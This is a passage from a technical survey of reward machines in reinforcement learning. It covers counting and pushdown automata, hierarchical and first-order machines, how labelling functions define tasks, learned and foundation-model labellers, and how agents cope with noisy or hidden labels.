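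Stacks can have far more configurations than counters. A stack with four possible symbols can hold 4ⁿ sequences of length n, and (4ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/3 of length n or less. That is 1,365 for n = 5, about 1.4 million for n = 10, and about 1.5 trillion for n = 20. In a real maze, walls rule out many of these sequences, but the growth is still exponential in general. If a machine can push several symbols per step, the exponent grows in proportion. With only one kind of symbol, the stack is a counter, and the growth is linear.

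To avoid this growth, Varricchione and colleagues let the policy see only the top k symbols, while the machine still uses the whole stack to compute the rewards. With four symbols, a top-1 policy distinguishes five cases (four symbols and the empty stack) and a top-2 policy distinguishes 21, however long the episode is. The top symbol is enough for the maze because it determines the correct move on the way back, and during the search the agent should just head for the treasure.

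Counters have no equivalent shortcut in Varricchione and colleagues' comparison, where the policy sees the full value of every counter. The paper uses a task called the marked palindrome to show that the number of counter values can be exponential too. The agent must produce a string of 0s and 1s, then a marker x, then the same string in reverse, as in 0, 1, 1, x, 1, 1, 0. Suppose an automaton were in the same state, with the same counter values, after two different strings of length m. If x and the reverse of the first string came next, it would have to accept both sequences or reject both, but only one is a palindrome. So an automaton with any fixed number of counters needs a different combination of state and counter values for each of the 2ᵐ strings, which is over a million combinations when m is 20.

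An agent that sees only part of the stack may be unable to learn the best policy. Varricchione and colleagues demonstrate this with PaintWorld, a small task in which each episode starts with one to five paint stains and the agent must request the right amount of soap. Each stain is represented by a symbol on the stack, so an agent that sees only the top two symbols can't tell two stains from five. Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents that saw between one and five symbols. Each additional symbol improved the result, and only the agent that saw the whole stack was optimal.

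To test whether the top k stack symbols are enough, the designer computes the optimal values for the full-stack problem and checks that situations with the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols always have the same value and the same best actions. If they do, a policy that ignores the rest of the stack can be optimal.

This test requires the designer to solve the full problem first, which the top-k policy was meant to avoid. It is also stricter than necessary. Suppose two agents in the maze are in the same cell on the way back, with the same top symbol, but one has three moves left and the other has five. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so k = 1 fails the test. But the best move is the same for both agents, so a top-1 policy is enough for the maze.

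### Experiments with counters

Bester and colleagues tested their method in LetterEnv, the grid of letters from the matching task. The agent had to observe A N times, then B, then C, then D N times. Over 40 trials, learning the task took far fewer steps with the counting automaton than with the reward-machine methods, because a single automaton covered all values of N, while the reward-machine methods used a separate machine and policy for each value.

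The size of this advantage depends on what the counting automaton is compared with. A single larger reward machine could have covered every N up to some limit, with about as many cases to learn as the counting automaton. The experiment shows that learning one policy for all N takes less training than learning many separate policies, but it doesn't show that using counters takes less training than using states.

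In the office task with mail and coffee, the counting automaton had three working states and two counters whatever the maximum amount of mail, while the number of states in the reward machine grew with that maximum. Counterfactual Q-learning with the counting automaton learned faster than the reward-machine methods in every case, averaged over five trials. This is surprising because the reward machine had one state for each combination of task stage and counter values, so both methods should have had similar information to learn from.

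Bester and colleagues also had ChatGPT translate a plain-English task into a formal language and then into an automaton. The task was to collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration, and agents with neural networks learned to do it. But the task doesn't need a counter, and the counting method performed about as well as ordinary reward machines. So the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can write a correct automaton for a task that does need one.

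### Experiments with stacks

Varricchione and colleagues compared four agents on a version of the matching task in which A has a 1 in 2 chance of changing to B after each visit. The agent that saw only the top of the stack and the one that used counterfactual Q-learning with a counter did best. The agents that saw the full stack or the full counter value, trained by ordinary Q-learning, improved only towards the end of training. The top symbol is enough here because, after the B, the agent only needs to know whether it has any C's left to visit. The agents also rarely had to count high, because N exceeds 10 in only about 1 in 1,000 episodes.

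The maze experiment used the same four kinds of agent on grids of three sizes.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees top symbol only | solved | solved | solved |
| Stack, sees everything | solved | not solved | not solved |
| Counters, ordinary Q-learning | solved | not solved | not solved |
| Counters, counterfactual Q-learning | not solved | not solved | not solved |

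The counting automaton stored the path as a number in base 4, with up, down, left and right as the digits 0 to 3. The path right, right, down becomes 3 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 16 = 31. On the twentieth move, a step right adds 3 × 4¹⁹, or about 825 billion. Each transition can add only a fixed amount, so the automaton needs exponentially many transitions to process one move. Episodes also had a real-time limit, which Varricchione and colleagues think cut off most episodes in the larger mazes. Counterfactual learning made the problem worse by adding exponentially many updates. The counter agents' failures therefore reflect slow arithmetic as well as difficulty in learning.

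In a harder version, the agent first finds a safe location and then looks for several treasures. After finding each one, it must retrace its path to the safe location, and at the end it must retrace the path from there to the exit. A stack suits this well, because the path to the safe location stays at the bottom while the machine adds and removes the path to each treasure above it. The top-symbol agent learned the task on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids, while the full-stack agent learned it on neither. Varricchione and colleagues left out the counter agents because of the exponential growth.

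The DeliverWorld experiment tested whether agents could handle longer tasks than they had trained on. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a list of the types of place to visit, such as a clothing shop, and the machine puts the list on its stack. Some agents used ordinary Q-learning, and others used a hierarchical method, in which one policy chooses the next subtask and other policies carry it out. After training on four deliveries, only the hierarchical agents learned to complete eight consistently, though the ordinary Q-learning agents also improved. All the agents saw only the top one or two symbols on the stack during training, so the longer list did not add cases to their low-level policies.

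In WaterWorld, the agent moves continuously among balls in a box. It first touches eight numbered balls, and for each one the machine pushes "odd" or "even" onto its stack. The agent must then go through this list in reverse, touching one of two other balls for each entry. Varricchione and colleagues trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural networks to act. One agent received the machine state and the top of the stack, one had no memory, and one had a recurrent network, which can learn to carry information between steps. On the smaller map, the agent with the machine succeeded almost immediately, while the recurrent agent improved but remained erratic. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine learned the task.

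This shows how much it helps to give an agent the right memory instead of leaving it to learn what to remember. The memory doesn't have to be a stack, though. The list never has more than eight entries, so an ordinary reward machine with a few hundred states could specify the same task.

### Hierarchies and first-order formulas

Other extensions make a reward machine smaller without letting it express new kinds of task. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one machine call another, which returns control when it finishes, like a subroutine in a computer program. For example, the machine for making a book calls one machine for making paper and another for making leather, in either order.

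The hierarchy uses a stack to track these calls. No machine may call itself, directly or through other machines, so each machine appears on the stack at most once. The stack therefore can't be taller than the number of machines and has only finitely many possible contents. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent ordinary reward machine, so these hierarchies can't express the matching task or path retracing for sequences and paths of unlimited length. A recursive machine could match each step out with a step back by calling itself in between, but the rule against circular calls excludes this.

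An ordinary reward machine can need exponentially more states than an equivalent set of machines that call one another. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two events in turn, and each higher machine calls the one below it twice. Ten levels take 30 states, three per machine. The full task is a sequence of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events, so an ordinary machine needs 1,025 states.

In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments with handwritten machines, agents learned at about the same speed with the hierarchy and the ordinary machine on the simplest of three crafting tasks, but faster with the hierarchy on the two harder ones. When the system had to infer the machine, it found a hierarchy for the book task and harder tasks in a few minutes at most, but could not find a useful ordinary machine within the two-hour limit. Limiting the library of callable machines to those a task needed made inference five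 to seven times faster in the crafting world.

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) introduces first-order reward machines, which shorten the conditions on the arrows. They can use formulas such as "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint", where an ordinary machine has to name each object. If the task is to visit six yellow checkpoints in any order, an ordinary machine has to track which of the 2⁶ = 64 possible subsets the agent has visited. A first-order machine can do this in one state, with a buffer that stores what the agent has seen since entering that state.

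The agent still needs to know which checkpoints it has visited, so Ardon and colleagues add a buffer to its input with one yes-or-no entry per checkpoint. There are still 64 possible combinations, but they are now represented in the buffer instead of the machine. For any fixed set of objects, these machines can't express more tasks than ordinary ones. Their advantage is that the same machine works when the number of objects changes.

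Ardon and colleagues tested this by reusing a machine for visiting two yellow checkpoints on maps that had four and six yellow checkpoints. The agent kept its policy for reaching the final goal and retrained its existing policy for visiting checkpoints. It learned much faster than an agent that started from scratch. In a longer task that combined "any blue" and "all yellow" with two further goals, their system inferred the correct first-order machine from experience, while the method for ordinary machines timed out.

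### The labelling function remains

All of these extensions still depend on a labelling function or something equivalent. Counting automata, pushdown machines and hierarchies read the same kind of label as an ordinary reward machine. First-order machines need more detailed labels that identify each object and its properties, and the Runtime Monitoring Language needs events that contain the right values. Symbolic reward machines instead work directly from the environment's observations.

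In the maze task, a small choice in the labelling function can undermine a correct machine. Varricchione and colleagues include the direction of every action in the label, whether or not the agent moves. If an agent tries to go up and hits a wall, the machine still pushes "up" onto the stack. On the way back, the machine will require a "down" in that cell, which may take the agent off its original path. An agent that retraces its path exactly would then fail the task. The designer can fix this without altering the machine by adding a direction to the label only when the agent changes cell.

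## Who decides what the propositions mean?

Because the labelling function determines when "coffee" and "office" are true, whoever writes it writes part of the task, and sometimes most of it.

### One machine, four tasks

Take the reward machine for the coffee task and leave it unchanged. A designer could define "office" as the single cell (4, 4), where the desk is, or as any of the nine cells in the room around it. "Coffee" could mean being on the coffee machine's cell, (3, 6), or being within one cell of it. If the agent starts at (4, 6) and γ = 0.9, each combination rewards a different shortest route:

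| "Coffee" is true | "Office" is true | Shortest rewarded route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| at (3, 6) | at (4, 4) | left, right, down, down | 0.73 |
| at (3, 6) | anywhere in the room | left, right, down | 0.81 |
| within one cell of (3, 6) | at (4, 4) | down, down | 0.90 |
| within one cell of (3, 6) | anywhere in the room | down | 1.00 |

With the room-sized office, the episode ends in the doorway at (4, 5), so the agent never brings the coffee to the desk. With the looser definition of "coffee", the starting cell counts as "coffee", and the agent goes to the office without visiting the coffee machine. Both routes are optimal for the same reward machine, each under its own labelling function. A grid of 108 cells allows 2¹⁰⁸ definitions of "office", or about 3 × 10³², and the reward machine works with any of them.

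*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a cleaning robot that must leave the house with the dishes washed, the stove wiped and the rubbish emptied. The propositions describe the state of the kitchen, so a chore counts as done if it never needed doing. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, so in 1 in 27 episodes the robot can leave without doing any chores. If the propositions described the robot's actions instead, the robot would have to wash dishes that were already clean.

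The reward machine for this task has eight working states, one for each subset of the three chores. A designer with access to the full state of the simulation could use just one working state and two propositions, "left with the kitchen clean" and "left with the kitchen dirty". The rewards would be the same, but almost the whole task would be in the labelling function, which a diagram of the machine doesn't show.

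### What the labels have to preserve

Write L*(h) for the trace that the labelling function produces from a history h, and R(h) for the reward the designer wants at the end of that history. A simple reward machine can give the intended rewards only if, for every pair of possible histories h and h′,

L*(h) = L*(h′) implies R(h) = R(h′).

Leaving "coffee" out of the vocabulary broke this condition, because the two routes to the office then had the same trace. Adding counters or stacks doesn't help, because the machine still reads only the trace.

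If the condition holds, the reward is a function of the trace, and a reward machine can compute it if a finite number of states is enough. A designer whose machine gives the wrong rewards therefore has to find out which requirement failed. The designer needs a counter or a stack if the task requires unlimited memory, or a new proposition and a way to detect it if the existing propositions miss a distinction that affects the reward.

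Suppose the coffee machine also makes decaf, and the labelling function outputs {coffee} for both drinks. A reward machine must then reward both deliveries or neither, even if the owner wants only regular coffee. Replacing the proposition "coffee" with "regular" and "decaf" fixes this without adding machine states, because only the condition on one transition changes.

Adding distinctions never rules out a task, since a machine can treat two labels alike, but someone has to build a detector for each new proposition. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) uses a large fixed vocabulary for grid worlds with keys, balls, squares and doors. A proposition may specify one of six colours for an object. For a door, it may also specify whether the door is open, closed or locked. This gives 49 ways to describe an object. Yet the proposition that stands for "open the door" is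 true when the agent is in front of an open door, even if the door was open from the start.

### Why people write labelling functions by hand

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) report in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement-learning methods based on formal languages use labelling functions that people designed around a simulator. These functions are easy to write because the simulator stores the position of every object, so checking whether the agent is "at the office" takes one comparison of coordinates.

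A robot with a camera has no variable that stores its position. Even a small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and none of them is the robot's position. The same office can produce very different numbers when the light changes or someone moves a chair.

Some propositions are also hard to define. Li, Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reaches an intersection and has to judge from cameras and laser sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing, what colour the light is, and what other drivers intend to do. The light has a definite colour even if the car can't see it, but another driver may not have decided what to do yet, and two careful people could label the same scene differently.

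Someone has to choose a threshold for a vague concept such as "close to the pillar" or "tidy". Simulated tasks involve such choices too. In one of Li, Chen and colleagues' tasks, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the proposition for touching it is true when the car is within a set distance, so changing that distance would slightly change the task.

### What checking a machine can prove

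Formal verification can prove many properties of a reward machine. For the coffee task, a program can prove that every trace containing coffee and later the office, with no decoration, earns the reward, and that no trace containing a decoration before the delivery does. It can also prove that the machine always has exactly one next state.

These are all statements about traces. Suppose someone puts a new vase in the corridor, and the labelling function's table lists only the old decorations. The agent knocks over the vase on its way to the office, the trace contains no {decoration}, and the reward is 1. The proof is still correct. To conclude that the agent gets no reward after breaking something, the designer needs a further premise, that the label includes "decoration" whenever the agent breaks a decoration, and nothing in the machine can establish this. Li, Klassen and colleagues make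 the same point about their own system, writing that a formal language is unambiguous given its propositions, which can themselves be ambiguous.

A proof that some trace earns the reward also doesn't show that the agent can produce that trace. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues generate tasks and grid worlds at random and often get impossible pairs, such as a task to open a red door in a world without doors. In other cases the right key exists but the agent can't reach it. They note that ruling out every impossible pair may require solving the task first. For the office grid, a program could search all 216 combinations of cell and machine state, but the search needs a complete model of the environment and its labels, which a robot in a real building doesn't have.

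### Putting the definitions on the arrows

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no separate labelling function, because their arrows carry formulas over the raw observation. An arrow marked "left inner office" in an ordinary machine might instead be marked 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. The machine follows the arrow whose formula is true, so no two arrows out of the same state must ever have formulas that are true at the same time.

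If a person writes the formulas in a symbolic reward machine, they are still writing a labelling function, but inside the machine. Krug and Neider confirmed in experiments that this is equivalent to using an ordinary machine with a matching labelling function. With the same random seeds, agents performed identically under both. The symbolic machine is still useful in practice because it works with standard environments, which output only an observation and a reward, and because anyone who reads it can see what "office" means.

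The learning algorithm can also find the formulas. The user supplies a template, such as a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A constraint solver then looks for bounds and a machine that together reproduce all the rewards seen so far. When a new episode contradicts the result, the algorithm adds that episode to its list and solves again.

Krug and Neider tested this on an office of 15 by 11 cells, where the agent had to visit two inner offices in order and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. In the grid version, the agents reached the best possible performance. In a version with continuous positions, the algorithm's bounds for the first office were off by about 0.002 at most, and the agents did well but not perfectly. A baseline agent that saw the last 100 observations and had no machine did much worse.

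The algorithm is guaranteed to eventually find an equivalent machine only if the templates can express the true conditions. Boxes suit rectangular rooms and coordinates, but they can only approximate a round zone. They are of little use for images because a box over pixels would require each pixel to stay within a fixed range, so a mug that moved slightly to the left would no longer be recognized. The algorithm also needs the environment to give the correct rewards, so some other program or person must already be able to tell when the agent has reached the office.

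### Learning the meanings from rewards

A neural network can handle images, and Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, train one to label them without ever showing it a correct label. The designer supplies the machine, and the environment supplies the rewards. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every symbol, with exactly one symbol true at a time. If pₜ(i) is the probability of symbol i at step t, and the matrix Mᵢ holds the machine's transitions for that symbol, the probabilities of the machine states are

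qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) qₜ₋₁Mᵢ.

These give a predicted reward, and training adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the reward that the agent actually received.

In the coffee task, suppose the machine is certainly in u₁ and the network gives an image a 70% chance of being "office" and a 30% chance of being an empty cell. The predicted probability of a reward of 1 is then 0.7. If the reward is 1, the error is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, and training makes "office" more likely for similar images. If the reward is 0, the error is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20, and training makes "office" less likely for those images.

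Umili and colleagues tested this in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a cell of lava. Agents that learned the labels this way did almost as well as agents with the true labelling function, and much better than recurrent networks with no machine. One weakness is that the layout never changed, so the network had to recognise only one image for each object.

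The method also needed frequent rewards. Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. If the only reward comes at the end, a successful episode shows that the last cell held one of the three objects, but not which one. Umili and colleagues therefore based the reward on how many steps of the task remained.

### When two groundings fit equally well

A grounding assigns meanings to symbols, and several groundings may fit the rewards even when rewards are frequent. In the task of visiting all three objects in any order, a network that swaps the labels "door" and "pickaxe" still predicts every reward correctly. Researchers call such a grounding a reasoning shortcut.

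For this task, 24 groundings fit perfectly, but only one is right. There are five symbols, including one for an empty cell, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to replace each symbol with one from the same set. To fit, a grounding can rearrange the pickaxe, lava and door symbols in 3! = 6 ways. The gem and the empty cell don't affect the task, so the network can use either of their two symbols for each, which gives 2² = 4 ways and a total of 6 × 4 = 24.

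A more detailed task can rule out some of these 24 groundings, but more data can't, because they all give the same rewards for every possible sequence of events. If the agent must also avoid the gem, and the rewards show when it doesn't, the network has to distinguish the gem from an empty cell, and 6 groundings remain. If the pickaxe must also come before the door, a grounding that swaps those two no longer fits the rewards.

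Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts these groundings from the machine alone. It found an average of 27.3 for tasks that involved visiting objects, sometimes in a set order, and 6 for tasks that also had objects to avoid. It took under a second per task, compared with about seven minutes for checking every replacement, so a designer could run it before training.

With limited data, a model can also learn the wrong meaning for a proposition. If every coffee machine in the training images stands beside a potted plant, a plant detector fits the rewards as well as a coffee-machine detector does. The algorithm can't find this kind of error because it uses only the structure of the task.

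A swapped grounding does no harm in the task that produced it, since the rewards come out the same, but it causes errors when someone reuses the labels. Given a new reward machine for "go to the door", the agent would go to the pickaxe. An engineer who read the trace to find out what the agent had done would also be misled.

### Many tasks, one set of meanings

Training on many tasks at once reduces this ambiguity, because a wrong grounding would have to fit all of them. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues train one labelling network on 10,000 tasks written in linear temporal logic. Each task has its own machine, but all the machines share the network. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task, −1 if it makes the task impossible, and 0 otherwise, so the method doesn't need the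 frequent rewards that Umili and colleagues used.

Pannacci and colleagues also changed the layout at random in every episode. In a grid world like the earlier one, the labelling network converged within a million frames, about 5% of the training run. The agents then did nearly as well as agents with the true labels, including on tasks longer than any in training:

| Grid-world tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method without labels |
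|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences in parallel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| The same, with longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| The same, with longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |

The numbers are average total rewards, where 1 means success in every episode. The learned labels were over 95% accurate on a continuous plane with coloured zones. Agents using them learned the parallel sequences but failed at the avoidance tasks. Agents given the true labels also failed at the avoidance tasks, so the learned labels were not the main obstacle.

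The method still assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step, so Pannacci and colleagues kept the coloured zones from overlapping. They point out that a designer can always treat each combination of propositions as a new symbol. With eight independent propositions, though, the network would have to distinguish 256 symbols. The symbols in their tests were all places, which are simpler to recognise than events or conditions such as "clean".

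Both this method and neural reward machines rely on rewards computed from the true labels. In the experiments, the simulator computed these rewards. Outside a simulator, a person could watch each episode and judge whether it succeeded, which is much less work than labelling every image. The meaning of "office" would then depend on what that person accepts as a delivery.

### Learning from labelled examples

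The most direct approach is to collect labelled examples and train a classifier. Li, Klassen and colleagues do this once for each environment and then use the classifier for any reward machine with the same vocabulary. When the agent trains on a new task, it receives no external rewards. It labels its own observations, runs the machine on those labels, and learns from the resulting rewards.

They tested this on a grid with coloured shapes, using 5,000 random trajectories of 100 steps. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, using 350 trajectories in which a person controlled the arm. No trajectory involved deliberately handling more than one box, yet the agent learned to pick up all three in order. On the grid, the agent scored between 94% and 100% on the three tasks with a maximum reward of 1. With the robot arm, it was less reliable at finding and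 lifting a green box that could be in a closed drawer, averaging 0.61 out of 1.

For comparison, Li, Klassen and colleagues used the same data to train a network that predicted rewards for whole tasks without a reward machine. On the robot tasks, agents trained with this network scored highly by its predictions but close to zero by the true labels. The data contained few or no examples of whole tasks, but many examples of most individual propositions.

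For the robot tasks, the agent needed both labels and estimates, learned from the same trajectories, of how close it was to making each proposition true. An agent that moves at random almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box, so with labels alone the agent scored zero on all the robot tasks.

In this approach, whoever labels the data decides what the propositions mean. The labels in these experiments came from a handwritten labelling function, although human annotators could also provide them. A classifier trained on the labels can at best reproduce the labeller's decisions, including the thresholds, and it has little evidence for how to label situations that the data doesn't cover.

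### Foundation models as labellers

A foundation model, such as a large language model that also accepts images, can label a scene without training data from the environment. Li, Chen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4o. In their Traffic Light task, a car in a small grid has to collect a package and return home without running a red light. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the grid, with the car shown as a red triangle, and asked it to name the colour of the cell containing the triangle.

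They then fed the answers into two simple methods for tracking the machine state and measured how much probability each method assigned to the true state, over 100 episodes of random driving. GPT-4o did nearly as well as a classifier trained on 2,000 labelled episodes and much better than a network with random weights.

This was a narrow test, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Naming the colour of a square is easy, and people had already decided which colours mattered and what they meant for the task. The test also measured only tracking accuracy and did not train an agent on the labels. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, so an agent may learn to reach scenes that the model gets wrong.

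### Foundation models as authors

Creus Castanver and colleagues had GPT-4o write the labelling functions along with the machines. The model receives the task description and a picture of the environment, then writes Python code for each proposition and a plain-English instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it has learned when a similar instruction appears in another task.

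The method also worked outside grid worlds. In a three-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. An agent with the generated machine and code consistently completed the sequence, while one without them made little progress. The method also raised success rates on most of the robot-arm tasks tested.

In these experiments, however, the environment's own reward also specified the task. The agent received this reward, added to the machine's reward, when it actually mined the diamond. The generated machine mainly guided the agent towards a goal that someone had already programmed. Without an environment reward like this, a mistake in the generated code becomes part of the task.

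Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write machines, code and instructions for 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models were correct much more often. Another language model graded the output, so a misreading that both models shared could have gone unnoticed.

When a model writes the labelling code, it also settles definitions that the request left open. Someone who asks for coffee "at the office" may not have thought about whether the doorway counts. A reviewer can find the answer in the code, which will contain the coordinates of either one cell or a whole room. A vision-language model that labels images directly produces no labelling code, so the reviewer has to test it on borderline cases, such as a robot holding a cup of coffee in the doorway.

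## What happens when labels are wrong or hidden?

Even when everyone agrees on what a proposition means, the agent's detectors can misjudge whether it is true. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to know whether it is passing a red light. Slush on the camera or glare from the sun can make the car mistake the colour. If a truck blocks the car's view of the light, even a perfect image classifier could only guess the colour.

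The consequences depend on where the reward comes from. Suppose a poster of a coffee cup hangs in the doorway at (4, 5), and the detector outputs "coffee" whenever the agent is there. An agent that starts at (4, 6) can fetch the coffee (left, right, down, down) or go straight into the office (down, down). With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Source of the reward | Fetch the coffee | Go straight in |
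|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.73 | 0 |
| The detector's labels | 0.73 | 0.90 |

If a person or a simulator computes the reward from the true labels, the agent may misjudge its own progress, but fetching the coffee still earns more reward than skipping it. If the reward instead comes from the faulty detector, skipping the coffee earns more, and further training makes the agent skip it more reliably.

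### Why one mistake lasts

The machine state is all that a reward machine retains of the past, so one wrong label can affect every later step. On the direct route, the poster has this effect:

| Move | Position | True label | Detected label | True machine state | Tracked machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 6) | { } | { } | u₀ | u₀ |
| down | (4, 5) | { } | {coffee} | u₀ | u₁ |
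| down | (4, 4) | {office} | {office} | u₀ | end |

The detector labels the last step correctly, but the tracked state is u₁ when it should be u₀, so the machine records a successful delivery. Even if the agent had wandered for an hour before that step, with every label correct, the result would have been the same, because the machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀.

A missed "coffee" does less harm in this task, because the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can return to the coffee machine with a few extra moves. A missed "decoration" is worse, because the machine never registers the breakage. In a machine that tracks whether a count is odd or even, one missed or false label makes every later state wrong until a second error reverses it.

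### How often an alarm is wrong

A sensor can be very accurate and still produce many false alarms if the event is rare. In an example from Parac and colleagues, coffee is present on 2 of 108 cells. The coffee sensor has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, meaning it fires on 99% of the steps where coffee is present and stays silent on 99% of the steps where it is absent.

If 10,800 steps are spread evenly over the grid, coffee is present on 200 of them, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. It also fires on 106 of the 10,600 steps without coffee, so only 198 of its 304 detections, or 65%, are correct. The sensor is much more reliable when it doesn't fire, because only 2 of those 10,496 steps have coffee.

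The office occupies a single cell, so an equally accurate office sensor would produce more false alarms (107) than true ones (99). The coffee sensor would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.9% for 95% of its alarms to be right.

These figures also depend on where the agent goes. On the four-move route to the coffee machine and the office, one label in five contains "coffee", and at that rate 96% of alarms would be correct. The sensor's alarms are therefore less reliable early in training, when the agent wanders almost at random, than later, when it heads straight for the coffee.

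The chance of a false alarm also grows over an episode, and one is enough to move the machine to u₁. If the sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each step without coffee, the chance of at least one in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Over 500 steps, the limit Parac and colleagues set for this task, it is over 99%.

This calculation assumes that errors on different steps are independent. With the poster they are not, because the agent makes the same error every time it goes to the doorway and no errors as long as it avoids it.

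### Agents trained on correct labels

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents trained with perfect labels perform with imperfect ones. They gave the agents a correct handwritten reward machine and trained them until they succeeded in every test episode. They then altered the label at each step with a set probability, either removing one of its propositions or replacing it with a random one.

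They used two small grid worlds, each with three rooms off a hallway, where the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent has to find it and eat it. In SymbolWorld, one room displays a symbol and sometimes an arrow, which tell the agent which symbol to go to and in which room. Ten agents in each world played 1,000 episodes at each noise level, with these success rates:

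| Chance of an altered label per step | CookieWorld | SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Most altered labels did no lasting harm. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so at the 1% level roughly 30% of such episodes contain at least one altered label. Yet under 2% of episodes failed. Many altered labels match no arrow out of the current machine state, so the machine stays in that state.

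The agents that failed in CookieWorld all ran out of time, while those that failed in SymbolWorld all went to the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti explain how a single altered label can send an agent to the wrong symbol. If the display shows a club and a left arrow, but noise turns the club into a spade the first time the agent reads it, the machine moves to the state for "spade, left". The agent then pursues the wrong goal for the rest of the episode, even if all later labels are correct.

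Random noise rarely changes that one label in a way that causes failure, which partly explains SymbolWorld's high success rates. An attacker who could choose which label to change would need to change only one. The figures in the table therefore measure robustness to random errors and don't show much about how well the system would withstand deliberate tampering.

### The machine state as a hidden variable

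Nodari and Cerutti's agents had no way to allow for errors because they had never encountered any in training. Li, Chen and colleagues studied agents that learn with unreliable labels from the start. In their framework, the true labelling function exists, but the agent never sees its output. The agent has its observations and a model that uses them to estimate something useful, such as which propositions are true. It also receives the true rewards during training, but has to act without them afterwards.

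When labels are wrong or hidden, the agent's problem is provably equivalent to a POMDP whose states are the pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. The pairs change just as they do with perfect labels, but the agent's observations depend only on s, so u is hidden. To act well, the agent has to infer u from its history of observations and actions.

The agent's detector isn't part of this POMDP. It computes its outputs from the history, which the agent already has, so a better detector cannot raise the best achievable return. A good detector can still make learning much easier by summarizing the history, even though it adds no information.

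Li, Chen and colleagues also asked whether it matters, in principle, that the agent can't see the true labels. It doesn't if the agent observes the full environment state, because the true label is then a fixed function of what the agent sees. With enough training, the agent could act as if it knew that function.

If part of the environment state is hidden, the true labels can contain information that the agent can't get any other way. For example, suppose an environment is in one of two hidden states, with equal probability, for a whole episode. One action earns 1 point per step in the first state, and another earns 1 point per step in the second. An agent without labels can only guess, so it averages half a point per step. If a proposition is true only in the first state, an agent that sees the true labels knows the state after one step and earns a full point on every step from then on.

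### Three ways to track the machine state

Any algorithm for POMDPs could be applied to this problem, including a recurrent network that learns for itself what to remember. But such an algorithm makes no use of the reward machine, which the designer has already written. Li, Chen and colleagues instead split the agent in two. One part estimates the machine state, and the other chooses actions based on the history and that estimate. They compared three ways to make the estimate:

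- **Naive tracking** takes the most likely label at each step and moves the machine as if that label were certain.
- **Independent updating** keeps a belief over machine states and updates it from the label probabilities at each step, as neural reward machines do. It treats the labels at different steps as independent.
- **History-based prediction** skips the labels and trains a network to predict the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history.

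In the coffee task, suppose the machine is known to be in u₀ and the detector gives "coffee" a probability of 0.3. Naive tracking leaves the machine in u₀. Independent updating produces a belief of 0.7 in u₀ and 0.3 in u₁. History-based prediction produces whatever belief its network has learned to assign to histories like this one.

Li, Chen and colleagues call a method consistent if it always produces the correct probability of each machine state given the history, provided the model it relies on is ideal. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full environment state, because an ideal detector can then reproduce the true labels. Under partial observation, only history-based prediction is consistent.

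Naive tracking fails because it can track only one machine state at a time. If the history leaves a 50% chance that the agent has coffee, no label can make it output 50%.

Independent updating fails for a less obvious reason, which is that it can't revise beliefs about past events. Suppose a coffee machine works half the time, and the agent can't see into its cup straight away. After one attempt, the belief in u₁ should be 0.5. If the agent then looks into the cup and finds it empty, the belief should drop to 0. But the update can only move probability along the reward machine's arrows, and no arrow leads from u₁ to u₀. Even an ideal detector can report only that no coffee has arrived on the current step, which leaves the belief at 0.5. Li, Chen and colleagues' proof uses an abstract environment with the same structure.

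### When errors repeat

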